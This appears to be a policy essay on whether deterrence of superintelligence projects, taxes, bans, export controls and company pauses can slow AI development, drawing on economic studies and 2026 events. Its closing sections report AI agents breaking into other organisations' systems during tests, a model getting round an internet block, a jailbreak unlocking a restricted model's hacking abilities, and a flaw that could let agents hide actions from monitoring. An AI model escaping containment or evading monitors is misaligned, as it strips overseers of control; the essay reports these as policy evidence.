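If China would lose nothing from a failed attempt to build superintelligence, even a 99% chance of successful sabotage won't deter it. If it would waste 10 on the project, sabotage has to succeed 78% of the time to deter it. If sanctions or fighting raised the total loss to 50, a 41% chance would be enough.

MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a determined state. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI draws on, where people play governments in an imagined crisis, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI therefore thinks a credible threat must include wider punishment. The formula supports this, but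 wider punishment also makes war more likely.

Mowshowitz likewise isn't sure what a few months of delay would achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Threats against especially risky methods might push it towards safer ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would have a clearer idea of its intentions.

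For someone worried about extinction, the tabletop exercises are also less discouraging than they seem, because both projects slowed down. A slowdown helps if safety work slows less. But a company under attack might move its best engineers from safety to security, and secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to test its models.

### Hidden projects and the danger of war

A state that expected sabotage could move its AI project underground or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and effort that the state would fall behind. Their argument gets weaker as training needs fewer chips.

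*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably couldn't stop it permanently. MAIM's defenders mostly agree. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable system with better verification.

Better security at frontier developers could make those years more dangerous. They might use AI to fix flaws in their software, and guard their buildings and staff more closely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missile strikes might be the only threat left. A government could then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way. War could also start because one government did not realise that its rival saw AI development as a threat worth fighting over.

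Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose a preventive war even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair reply to critics of MAIM as a description, but governments that follow it as a recommendation would also change what counts as normal. Companies now train large models legally and openly, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to become more willing to see an attempt at superintelligence as an act of war. An official who accepted this might attack a project that was never going to produce superintelligence.

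Nobody has shown whether MAIM would make nuclear war more or less likely than an unrestrained race would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine which is worse. Delaney thinks the choice also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to let the United States dominate it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a major pause could accept a fairly high risk of escalation, while someone who expects alignment to go well would have little reason to.

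Some RAND researchers want to avoid the threats altogether. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting the country's technological progress. If neither side could gain a decisive advantage by striking or by finishing first, both might feel safe enough to avoid war. But this strategy would do little to reduce the risk that a superintelligence escapes its maker's control, because companies could develop one as fast as before.

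### Whether racing is worth it without threats

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments overestimate what they would gain from racing. A country can dominate others with AI only while it controls the AI, and rapid automated research makes a loss of control more likely. Rivals might also steal the model before the country could use its advantage. Racing also makes rivals more likely to race, so a government that claims to be responding to a race may help start one.

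They illustrate this with payoffs for a country and its rival. On the view they reject, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. To account for the dangers of a race and the doubtful prospect of domination, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

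With those numbers, however, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A small expected loss from sabotage would make restraint the better choice for each government, provided it expected the other to hold back too. MAIM is more promising in this role than in deterring a state that believes it can rule the world, because the threat would have to outweigh only the benefit that remained after the state had considered the danger to itself.

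*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These models can help identify the conditions under which restraint makes sense, but their numbers aren't estimates of what officials in Washington or Beijing believe.

### What MAIM could do about extinction

MAIM is meant to deter bids for dominance, but AI development can be dangerous without one. If the United States and China advanced at the same speed, neither would have much reason to fear being left behind, but both could still build systems they couldn't control. A country could also catch up by stealing its rival's model, which would make domination less likely but give two governments the same dangerous system.

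Governments would slow development itself only if they threatened sabotage over the risk of losing control of AI as well as the risk of domination by a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues include loss of control in their argument, and fully automated research is a sensible place to draw the line because it could lead to either outcome. But a government that feared only domination might tolerate a rival's automated research once its own had caught up.

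The effect of deterrence on alignment is also uncertain. A delay gives researchers more time, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about what states would train their systems to do in the meantime. An AI that must monitor and defeat a powerful enemy has strong incentives to seek power, and its designers have reasons to encourage this. They add that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it's unclear how much worse deterrence would make the problem.

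MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States can monitor these more easily than they can judge how close a rival is to automated research, and an attack would come long before the most dangerous stage. The earlier line would also deny people some of the benefits of AI. Deterrence of this kind would slow development in general and could enforce the sort of treaty MIRI has drafted.

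Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to agreements. They argue that wary states wouldn't accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that mutual threats would give them a reason to develop ways to verify compliance. But those threats could instead lead each side to hide its projects. The threat of sabotage would probably be more useful as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a way to obtain one. Under a treaty, the two governments would already have agreed on a limit, such as a number of chips, so they wouldn't have to guess when a rival's research had become a bid for dominance.

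## Have taxes, bans and lost profits slowed other technologies?

Governments have taxed, banned and cut funding for many technologies besides AI, and economists have measured some of the results. Inventors respond to money, partly by moving elsewhere. A few bans have lasted for decades, mostly where people could easily do without the technology.

### Bigger markets bring more drugs

The best evidence on how profit affects innovation comes from medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American baby boom to predict the market for different drugs. They didn't compare innovation with actual sales because a good new drug creates its own market. As the boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take, for reasons unrelated to research. Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories,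 estimated what each age group spends on each, and compared the predicted markets with official approvals from 1970 to 2000. When the potential market for a category was 1% larger, about 4% more new non-generic drugs entered it.

Economists call this ratio an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in whatever caused it. The elasticity of 4 here is relative to the potential market, which is predicted only from age and income. In another set of data, actual sales also grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in the potential market. Acemoglu and Linn therefore consider their results consistent with innovation that rises in proportion to actual sales, an elasticity of about 1.

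Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, with a preferred elasticity of 0.23. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient. To separate demand from the effect of new drugs on sales, they predicted sales from national income and the number of deaths from each type of disease. They suggest that companies may have already made the easiest discoveries, and that new drugs may compete with each other and reduce everyone's margins.

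For a large change in revenue, the elasticity is used as an exponent. If revenue falls by 20%, innovation falls to its previous level multiplied by 0.8 to the power of the elasticity. The last column below shows how long five years of AI progress would take if it slowed in the same proportion.

| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Fall in innovation | Time for five years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
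| 0.23 | New drugs (Dubois and colleagues) | 5% | 5.3 years |
| 0.5 | Typical of earlier drug studies | 11% | 5.6 years |
| 1 | New drugs, by actual sales (Acemoglu and Linn) | 20% | 6.3 years |
| 2.8 | Early clinical trials after a new US drug subsidy | 46% | 9.3 years |

Dubois and colleagues took the highest figure in the table from another study. They point out that the number of trials may respond more than the number of successful drugs, because the extra trials could be less likely to succeed. The first three rows are therefore a better guide. They suggest that a 20% cut would delay a result five years away by between three and fifteen months.

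These elasticities measure the response to revenue, but they also apply to profit before research costs if production costs are a steady share of sales. Dubois and colleagues put that share at about half, and estimate that one more new drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. That leaves $1.25 billion for research, compared with accounting estimates of $800 million to $1 billion per drug. If sales fell by 20%, only $1 billion would be left, so drugs with slightly weaker prospects would no longer be worth developing.

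The table is not a forecast for AI. Large drug companies can pay for research from existing sales, while OpenAI depends on investors who could all lose confidence at once, so the response could be much larger than any in the table. Drug research also responds slowly. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug companies react to market changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead, while AI developers plan over much shorter periods.

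### Taxes move inventors as well as discouraging them

Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, followed everyone who had patented in the United States since 1920 and compared their work with the taxes in each state. A state might change its taxes because its economy was already doing well or badly, which would distort the comparison. As one check, the researchers used only changes in federal tax, which no single state controls.

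Akcigit and colleagues express their elasticities in terms of the share of income left after tax. Suppose companies in a state keep 64% of their profits instead of 80%, a fall of 20%. Each inventor at a company would produce about 10% fewer patents, based on the elasticity of 0.49 found for such inventors. The state as a whole would lose between 25% and 46% of its patents, because its elasticity is between 1.3 and 2.8. Most of the state's loss comes from inventors who choose to live in other states, which gain those patents.

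Taxing companies reduces innovation, but data from a single state greatly exaggerate the reduction. A country would likewise overestimate the effect of an AI tax if it judged the tax by how many researchers had left, since they could continue their work elsewhere. Moving abroad is harder than moving from California to Texas, though not for everyone. In earlier international research that Akcigit and colleagues cite, when the amount star inventors kept after tax rose by 1%, the number of foreign star inventors in a country rose by about 1%, while the number from the country itself rose by only 0.03%. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad.

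Higher taxes reduced important inventions along with trivial ones, so the average quality of patents, as measured by citations, didn't change. This is a drawback for most tax policy, but a tax meant to slow a dangerous field would need to reduce important inventions.

### Dearer fuel changed what car makers invented

A price can also change the direction of research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied car patents across 80 countries over several decades. It counted only inventions that companies had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, since few companies would pay for all three unless the idea was valuable. Each car maker faces its own average fuel price, because fuel taxes differ between countries and car makers sell in different markets. General Motors, for example, depends more on American drivers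 and Toyota on Japanese ones.

When fuel prices rose, companies patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less for combustion engines. But companies that already had many combustion patents tended to keep producing more of them. What other companies near their inventors were working on also influenced them. If past work shapes AI research in the same way, a tax introduced after companies have spent years scaling up language models would have to be higher than an earlier one to redirect them.

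Car makers could turn to a cleaner product that did the same job. Some of their research also fell between clean and dirty technology, because it made combustion engines more efficient. In the model that Aghion and colleagues use, higher fuel prices have an uncertain effect on this research, because they shrink the market for such engines but make every litre saved more valuable. Acemoglu and Linn describe research on a similar change in the air conditioners sold by the retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, these became cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade they became much more efficient while their cost barely changed, and the researchers attributed this to higher energy prices. A tax on compute could likewise encourage research into algorithms that need less of it.

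### Data-protection law hit new companies hardest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue. The EU adopted it to protect privacy, not to slow technology, so its effects give a rough idea of how compliance costs and legal uncertainty alone can affect technological development.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, the number of monthly deals in European ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more heavily on data. It was also larger in the first six months than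 in the next six, which suggests that uncertainty accounted for some of it.

This kind of comparison can overstate the worldwide loss. Suppose Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and investors moved 15 of Europe's to America. Europe would then have 85 and America 115, a gap of 26%, even though the total hadn't fallen. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so deals moving to America can't explain the whole gap. Still, the worldwide loss was probably smaller than the gap they measured.

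Foreign investors pulled back more clearly than local ones. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate that American-led venture deals in Europe fell by about 21%. European-led deals fell by about 13%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join European-led deals, presumably because a local partner understood the rules better.

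The effect on phone apps looks even larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between July 2016 and October 2019. When GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the law also kept out products that people would have wanted.

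Janßen and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based. Other changes in Google's store at the same time could account for part of the fall. Their survey of 650 German developers gives some independent evidence that the law contributed. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

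Both effects fell mainly on small or new businesses. Needing a lawyer may make someone who writes apps at home give up, but it won't stop a company that spends billions on a training run. Similar rules for AI could reduce the number of start-ups while the frontier developers continued with fewer competitors.

### Cutting off public money

Governments have more direct control over research that they fund. From August 2001 to March 2009, the US federal government refused to fund research on human embryonic stem cells extracted after the policy began (*Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States*, 2015), but it allowed limited funding for some older cells. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue, but extracting them normally destroys an embryo. Privately funded research remained legal.

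In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to estimate how American stem cell research would have developed without the limits on funding. They found that research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Elite American universities and researchers with foreign partners then led a recovery, and research also grew in countries without such limits. Furman and colleagues conclude that scientists respond strategically to limits on funding.

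In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the limits on federal funding increased total funding by prompting states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. That may be true, but the extra money didn't prevent the initial delay. The field was only three years old in 2001, so few laboratories had the skills to continue without federal support. In 2007, researchers made ordinary human skin cells behave much like embryonic ones, and many projects no longer needed embryos.

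Even a short interruption in funding can change researchers' plans. In 2010, a court blocked federal funding again for a few weeks. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that, of 370 stem-cell researchers, 50 were delaying work on embryonic cells and 34, roughly one in ten, were moving away from it. Most carried on, but the effect was noticeable for such a short ban.

The funding pause on gain-of-function research was narrower. In this debate, the term means experiments that might make a virus more dangerous or easier to transmit. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, and officials later exempted roughly half. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

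Accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories had embarrassed the government earlier in 2014, so officials would probably have become more cautious even without a pause. Nobody recorded how much work moved to other funders or countries. The pause clearly delayed some American experiments and led to a new procedure, but it didn't settle whether scientists should do this research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered new restrictions on funding for the research.

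### Crops and reactors

Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops has lasted much longer. The EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay broke trade rules. Approvals resumed, but since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. The only modified crop European farmers grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

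The restriction slowed cultivation in Europe without stopping the technology. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted modified crops on a huge scale, and Europe imports millions of tonnes of their soya for animal feed. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina, where the public was more accepting. Regulation wasn't the only reason for the slowdown in Europe. When the crops arrived, Europeans had just lived through the mad cow crisis and distrusted official assurances about food, supermarkets didn't want to lose customers, and the crops offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

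Nuclear power slowed in far more places. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023. Elsewhere, safety rules and legal challenges made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

It is hard to say how much of this decline was due to restraint. American utilities began cancelling reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high, and coal was available. Later, cheap gas made new reactors even less attractive. Meanwhile, France built dozens of reactors, and China is now building more than any other country. Navies kept their nuclear submarines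 regardless of what voters thought of nuclear power stations.

### What makes restraint last

Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts lists other valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or genetically modify babies, even though no global agreement coordinates countries on this. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

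Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than we tend to think. The evidence on drugs and taxes partly supports her, because it shows that responses to profit are limited. But profit has a much stronger effect in some fields than in others, and the four political cases suggest that several other conditions matter too.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | US stem-cell funding | Gain-of-function pause | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
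|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Yes, a handful of seed companies | No, many universities | Yes, a small field | Yes | Good for now: a few companies lead |
| Visible activity | Yes, fields | Partly, through publications | Little, ordinary laboratories | Yes | Mixed: data centres are visible, algorithms are not |
| Good substitutes | Yes, ordinary crops and imports | Few until 2007 | Some safer experiments | Yes, coal and gas | Mixed: older models suit many customers |
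| Little military value | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of biodefence | Yes for power stations, no for submarines | Poor: armed forces want it |
| Public support | Strong | Divided | Little public interest | Strong after accidents | Fairly good: most Americans want slower progress |
| Result | Over 25 years | Under 8 years, weaker after 2 | 3 years | Decades in some countries | |

The availability of substitutes seems to explain much of why restraint on other technologies lasted. Europeans gave up very little by growing ordinary maize instead of genetically modified maize, and a country without reactors could burn coal. AI customers could often manage with existing models, as long as their competitors had to as well. Last year's model is no longer a good substitute for a bank whose rivals can use a much better one. Restraint on AI would therefore probably last longer if it covered everyone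 in a market.

Frontier AI scores worst on military value. The 1972 biological weapons treaty shows how states can break a ban on a technology that is militarily valuable and easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Outsiders learned its true size only after defectors described it around 1990. A secret AI project would be easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, at least as long as it needs so many chips.

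Public support for restricting a technology is easier to win than to keep. The 1986 Chernobyl accident turned many Europeans against nuclear power, but several governments changed their minds decades later because they were worried about climate change and Russian gas. Support for slowing AI might fade in the same way if people came to expect AI to improve medicine.

The number of developers matters less than one might infer from the table, since gain-of-function research also involved few laboratories and the pause lasted only three years. But that pause was always meant to be temporary, so its end should not be counted as a failure. It gave officials time to design a review procedure, and a short pause on AI could similarly give governments time to prepare safety rules.

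On these conditions, frontier AI most resembles nuclear technology as a whole. Governments could probably slow the commercial side for a long time in some countries, if voters stayed worried and companies had something else to sell. It would be much harder to stop the military side, or a large country that wanted the technology and could build it.

### The cases nobody counts

Grace looked for technologies that people had slowed, so her list can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Twenty successes would be impressive out of 25 attempts, but much less so out of 200, most of them forgotten. A technology on the list may also have been slowed in only some countries. Fracking is on the list, and France banned it in 2011, but fracking also made the United States the world's largest oil producer.

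Failed attempts to slow a technology are often forgotten because the technology soon seems ordinary. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Programmers shared it online anyway, and one group of supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, and people now use encryption whenever they shop online. This case belongs among the precedents for AI because the software had military value and people could copy it for free.

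Technologies that nobody built are even harder to count. A drug that a company drops early has no sales or patients, and most people never hear of it. Janßen and colleagues could estimate how many apps were missing only because Google's store had a steady flow of new ones before the law changed. No similar record exists for a technology that people abandoned before it had a market. We underestimate how common restraint is when we overlook these cases, and how difficult it is when we forget failed bans.

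Some technologies have also been delayed without anyone trying to restrain them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to AI Impacts nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace uses this as evidence that even very valuable technologies can stall over small obstacles. The example is less relevant to persuading frontier AI companies to stop, because they have already seen the technology's value and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

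A ban that has held so far may still fail. Bans on human cloning count as a success because nobody is known to have cloned a person, but a single clone would change that.

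## Have measures so far changed the pace of AI development?

No law, government order or company pause has yet visibly changed the trend in frontier AI progress. In 2026 government action and safety incidents delayed several products by weeks, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. American controls on chip exports have lasted much longer and have probably held Chinese developers back, though nobody can say by how much. The available measures of progress are too coarse to detect a delay of a few weeks, so some of these steps may have had undetected effects.

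### How to measure the pace

The most useful single measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year.

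The scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch also recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old results by a few points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 162 in an analysis later that month. One point equals nearly four weeks of progress at the current rate, but this change probably reflects the recalculation.

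An average score can also hide differences between subjects. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the scores by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who worries about AI systems building their successors might care more about software engineering, and OpenAI's launch didn't advance the frontier there.

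High benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's jobs. None of them, including the two that now lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Capability is also outpacing the tests designed to measure it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a test that every model nearly passes can't measure much further progress.

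METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. By late 2026 the measure was of little use for the most capable models. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that one new OpenAI model cheated so much that its testers couldn't measure it.

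Training compute is a useful measure because a restriction should affect it before affecting any benchmark score. But developers rarely publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips, electricity and running time. It also doesn't capture improvements in algorithms, and it leaves out experiments before the final run, which may use most research compute.

Release dates are public and exact, but they show when a company chose to sell a model, which can be later than when it was able to build it. A company can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it. A rule that only delayed releases could therefore make AI development look slower without slowing work on the next model.

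### A late product is not a slower frontier

If one product comes out late, customers can often use another, and if a whole company stops, its rivals can pass it. The frontier slows only if every developer near it slows, or if the leader stops and nobody is close behind.

Like a country, a company that stops alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. OpenAI's two-point lead in September amounted to about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. Two points is within the index's margin of error, so OpenAI may not have been ahead at all.

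### Chip export controls and China

In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Its stated concern was Chinese military power, not extinction. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip that communicated more slowly with other chips to stay within the limit. The government banned the H800 a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model behind its well-known R1.

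The government has since tightened and then loosened the rules. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It allowed sales again that summer, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The policy has therefore never stayed constant long enough for anyone to measure its effect.

Epoch's scores give a rough idea of the gap. The table lists six Chinese models that were the country's best when they came out, each with the first American model to score at least as high.

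| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 15 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5 months |
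| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 months |

The recent decline from seven months to four may not be real. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag would be seven months at the bottom of that range and less than three months at the top.

The lag is clearly shorter than it was in mid-2024, but this is weak evidence that the controls failed. Chinese companies might have caught up completely by now if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had an interest in saying so, but his statement is more direct evidence of the controls' effect than the size of the gap is. The controls can't explain why China started so far behind, though, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before they began.

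On the other hand, Chinese developers can read American research and train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. This makes it easier to stay a few months behind than to take the lead, with or without export controls. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would have been without the controls. If they would have been level, the controls explain the whole lag of four to seven months, but if they would have been two months behind anyway, the controls explain only two to five months of it.

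The index also scores a single copy of a model and doesn't account for how many copies a country can run. A company short of chips might build an excellent model but have too little compute to serve hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of automated researchers. Export controls may limit the quantity of Chinese AI more than its quality, and the table would not show that.

The main limitation of the controls for reducing extinction risk is that they slow developers that are behind rather than those in the lead. They may give American companies more room to be careful, but they do not require the companies to take more care.

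### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer rather than sort them by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

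The government imposed the export controls because of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a method that the government said gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which is exceptionally good at exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

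The order therefore delayed two products by less than three weeks. Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch's index at the time, 162.5, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still on sale with 161.7. By that measure customers lost about three weeks of progress, although the loss was probably greater for people who wanted Mythos for cybersecurity. The order didn't forbid training, but it might have interrupted research by shutting foreign employees out of Anthropic's best model. Even so, Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on the day the controls ended and Opus 5 in late July. Neither beat Fable 5, which could mean that the order slowed the company down, or just that it had planned both as cheaper models.

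The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. Epoch dates the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July and scores it at 161, a little below models that people could already buy, so an earlier release wouldn't have moved the measured frontier.

The more lasting effect may be on what developers expect. Before June, a company could assume that it could keep selling a model once it had launched it. Now it knows that officials can stop sales within days, which lowers the expected profit from launching anything they might consider dangerous. This also gives the company a reason to involve officials earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 before lifting the order. But officials were worried about hackers, and a company could address that concern without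 making its system any less likely to escape the company's control.

### European rules and grid connections

European rules have delayed the release of some AI products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, after the Irish data-protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta's AI assistant reached Americans in September 2023 and Europeans only in March 2025. In 2024 Meta also withheld some of its open models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

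All of this affected European customers, while the companies kept training models in the United States. The companies lost a little revenue and may have become more careful about personal data, but there is no obvious way for this to have slowed frontier development. A rule about sales in one region would do that only if the region were so valuable that developers changed their models for everyone, or if lost sales left them short of money for research.

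Limits on data centres affect training more directly, but slowly. When Texas paused data-centre connections in August 2026, chips already running there stayed on. The pause can affect only capacity that would have opened later, and models trained on that capacity would have come later still, so no effect should be expected in November's benchmark results. A company can also build in another state or generate its own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines.

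Such limits would have to be large to delay AI development by much. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Corsummit, a summary of the Stanford report. If restrictions across many places cut this to 2.5-fold for one year, capacity would end the year 24% lower than it would otherwise have been, a delay of less than three months. The delay would grow if the restrictions stayed. Some of the projects that a pause blocks would have been late anyway, because grid connections were already scarce before the restrictions.

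### The company pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers or got around their own restrictions. During a cybersecurity test in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during its own tests.

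| When | Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and concern about its next model |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Start delayed | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Break-ins during tests |
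| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model that got around an internet block |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, though a successor followed in November | Poor results in internal tests |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, is now a large part of how companies improve their models, so these pauses interrupted important work. But each applied to only one company and lasted several weeks at most. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, started its delayed run ten days later, and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra still set a record, though it might have come out sooner without the pause.

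The September halt was the broadest. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, possibly a misprint for 20 September, which fits the 11 days reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to rebuild its defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work to offline environments, and the company then had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.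 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

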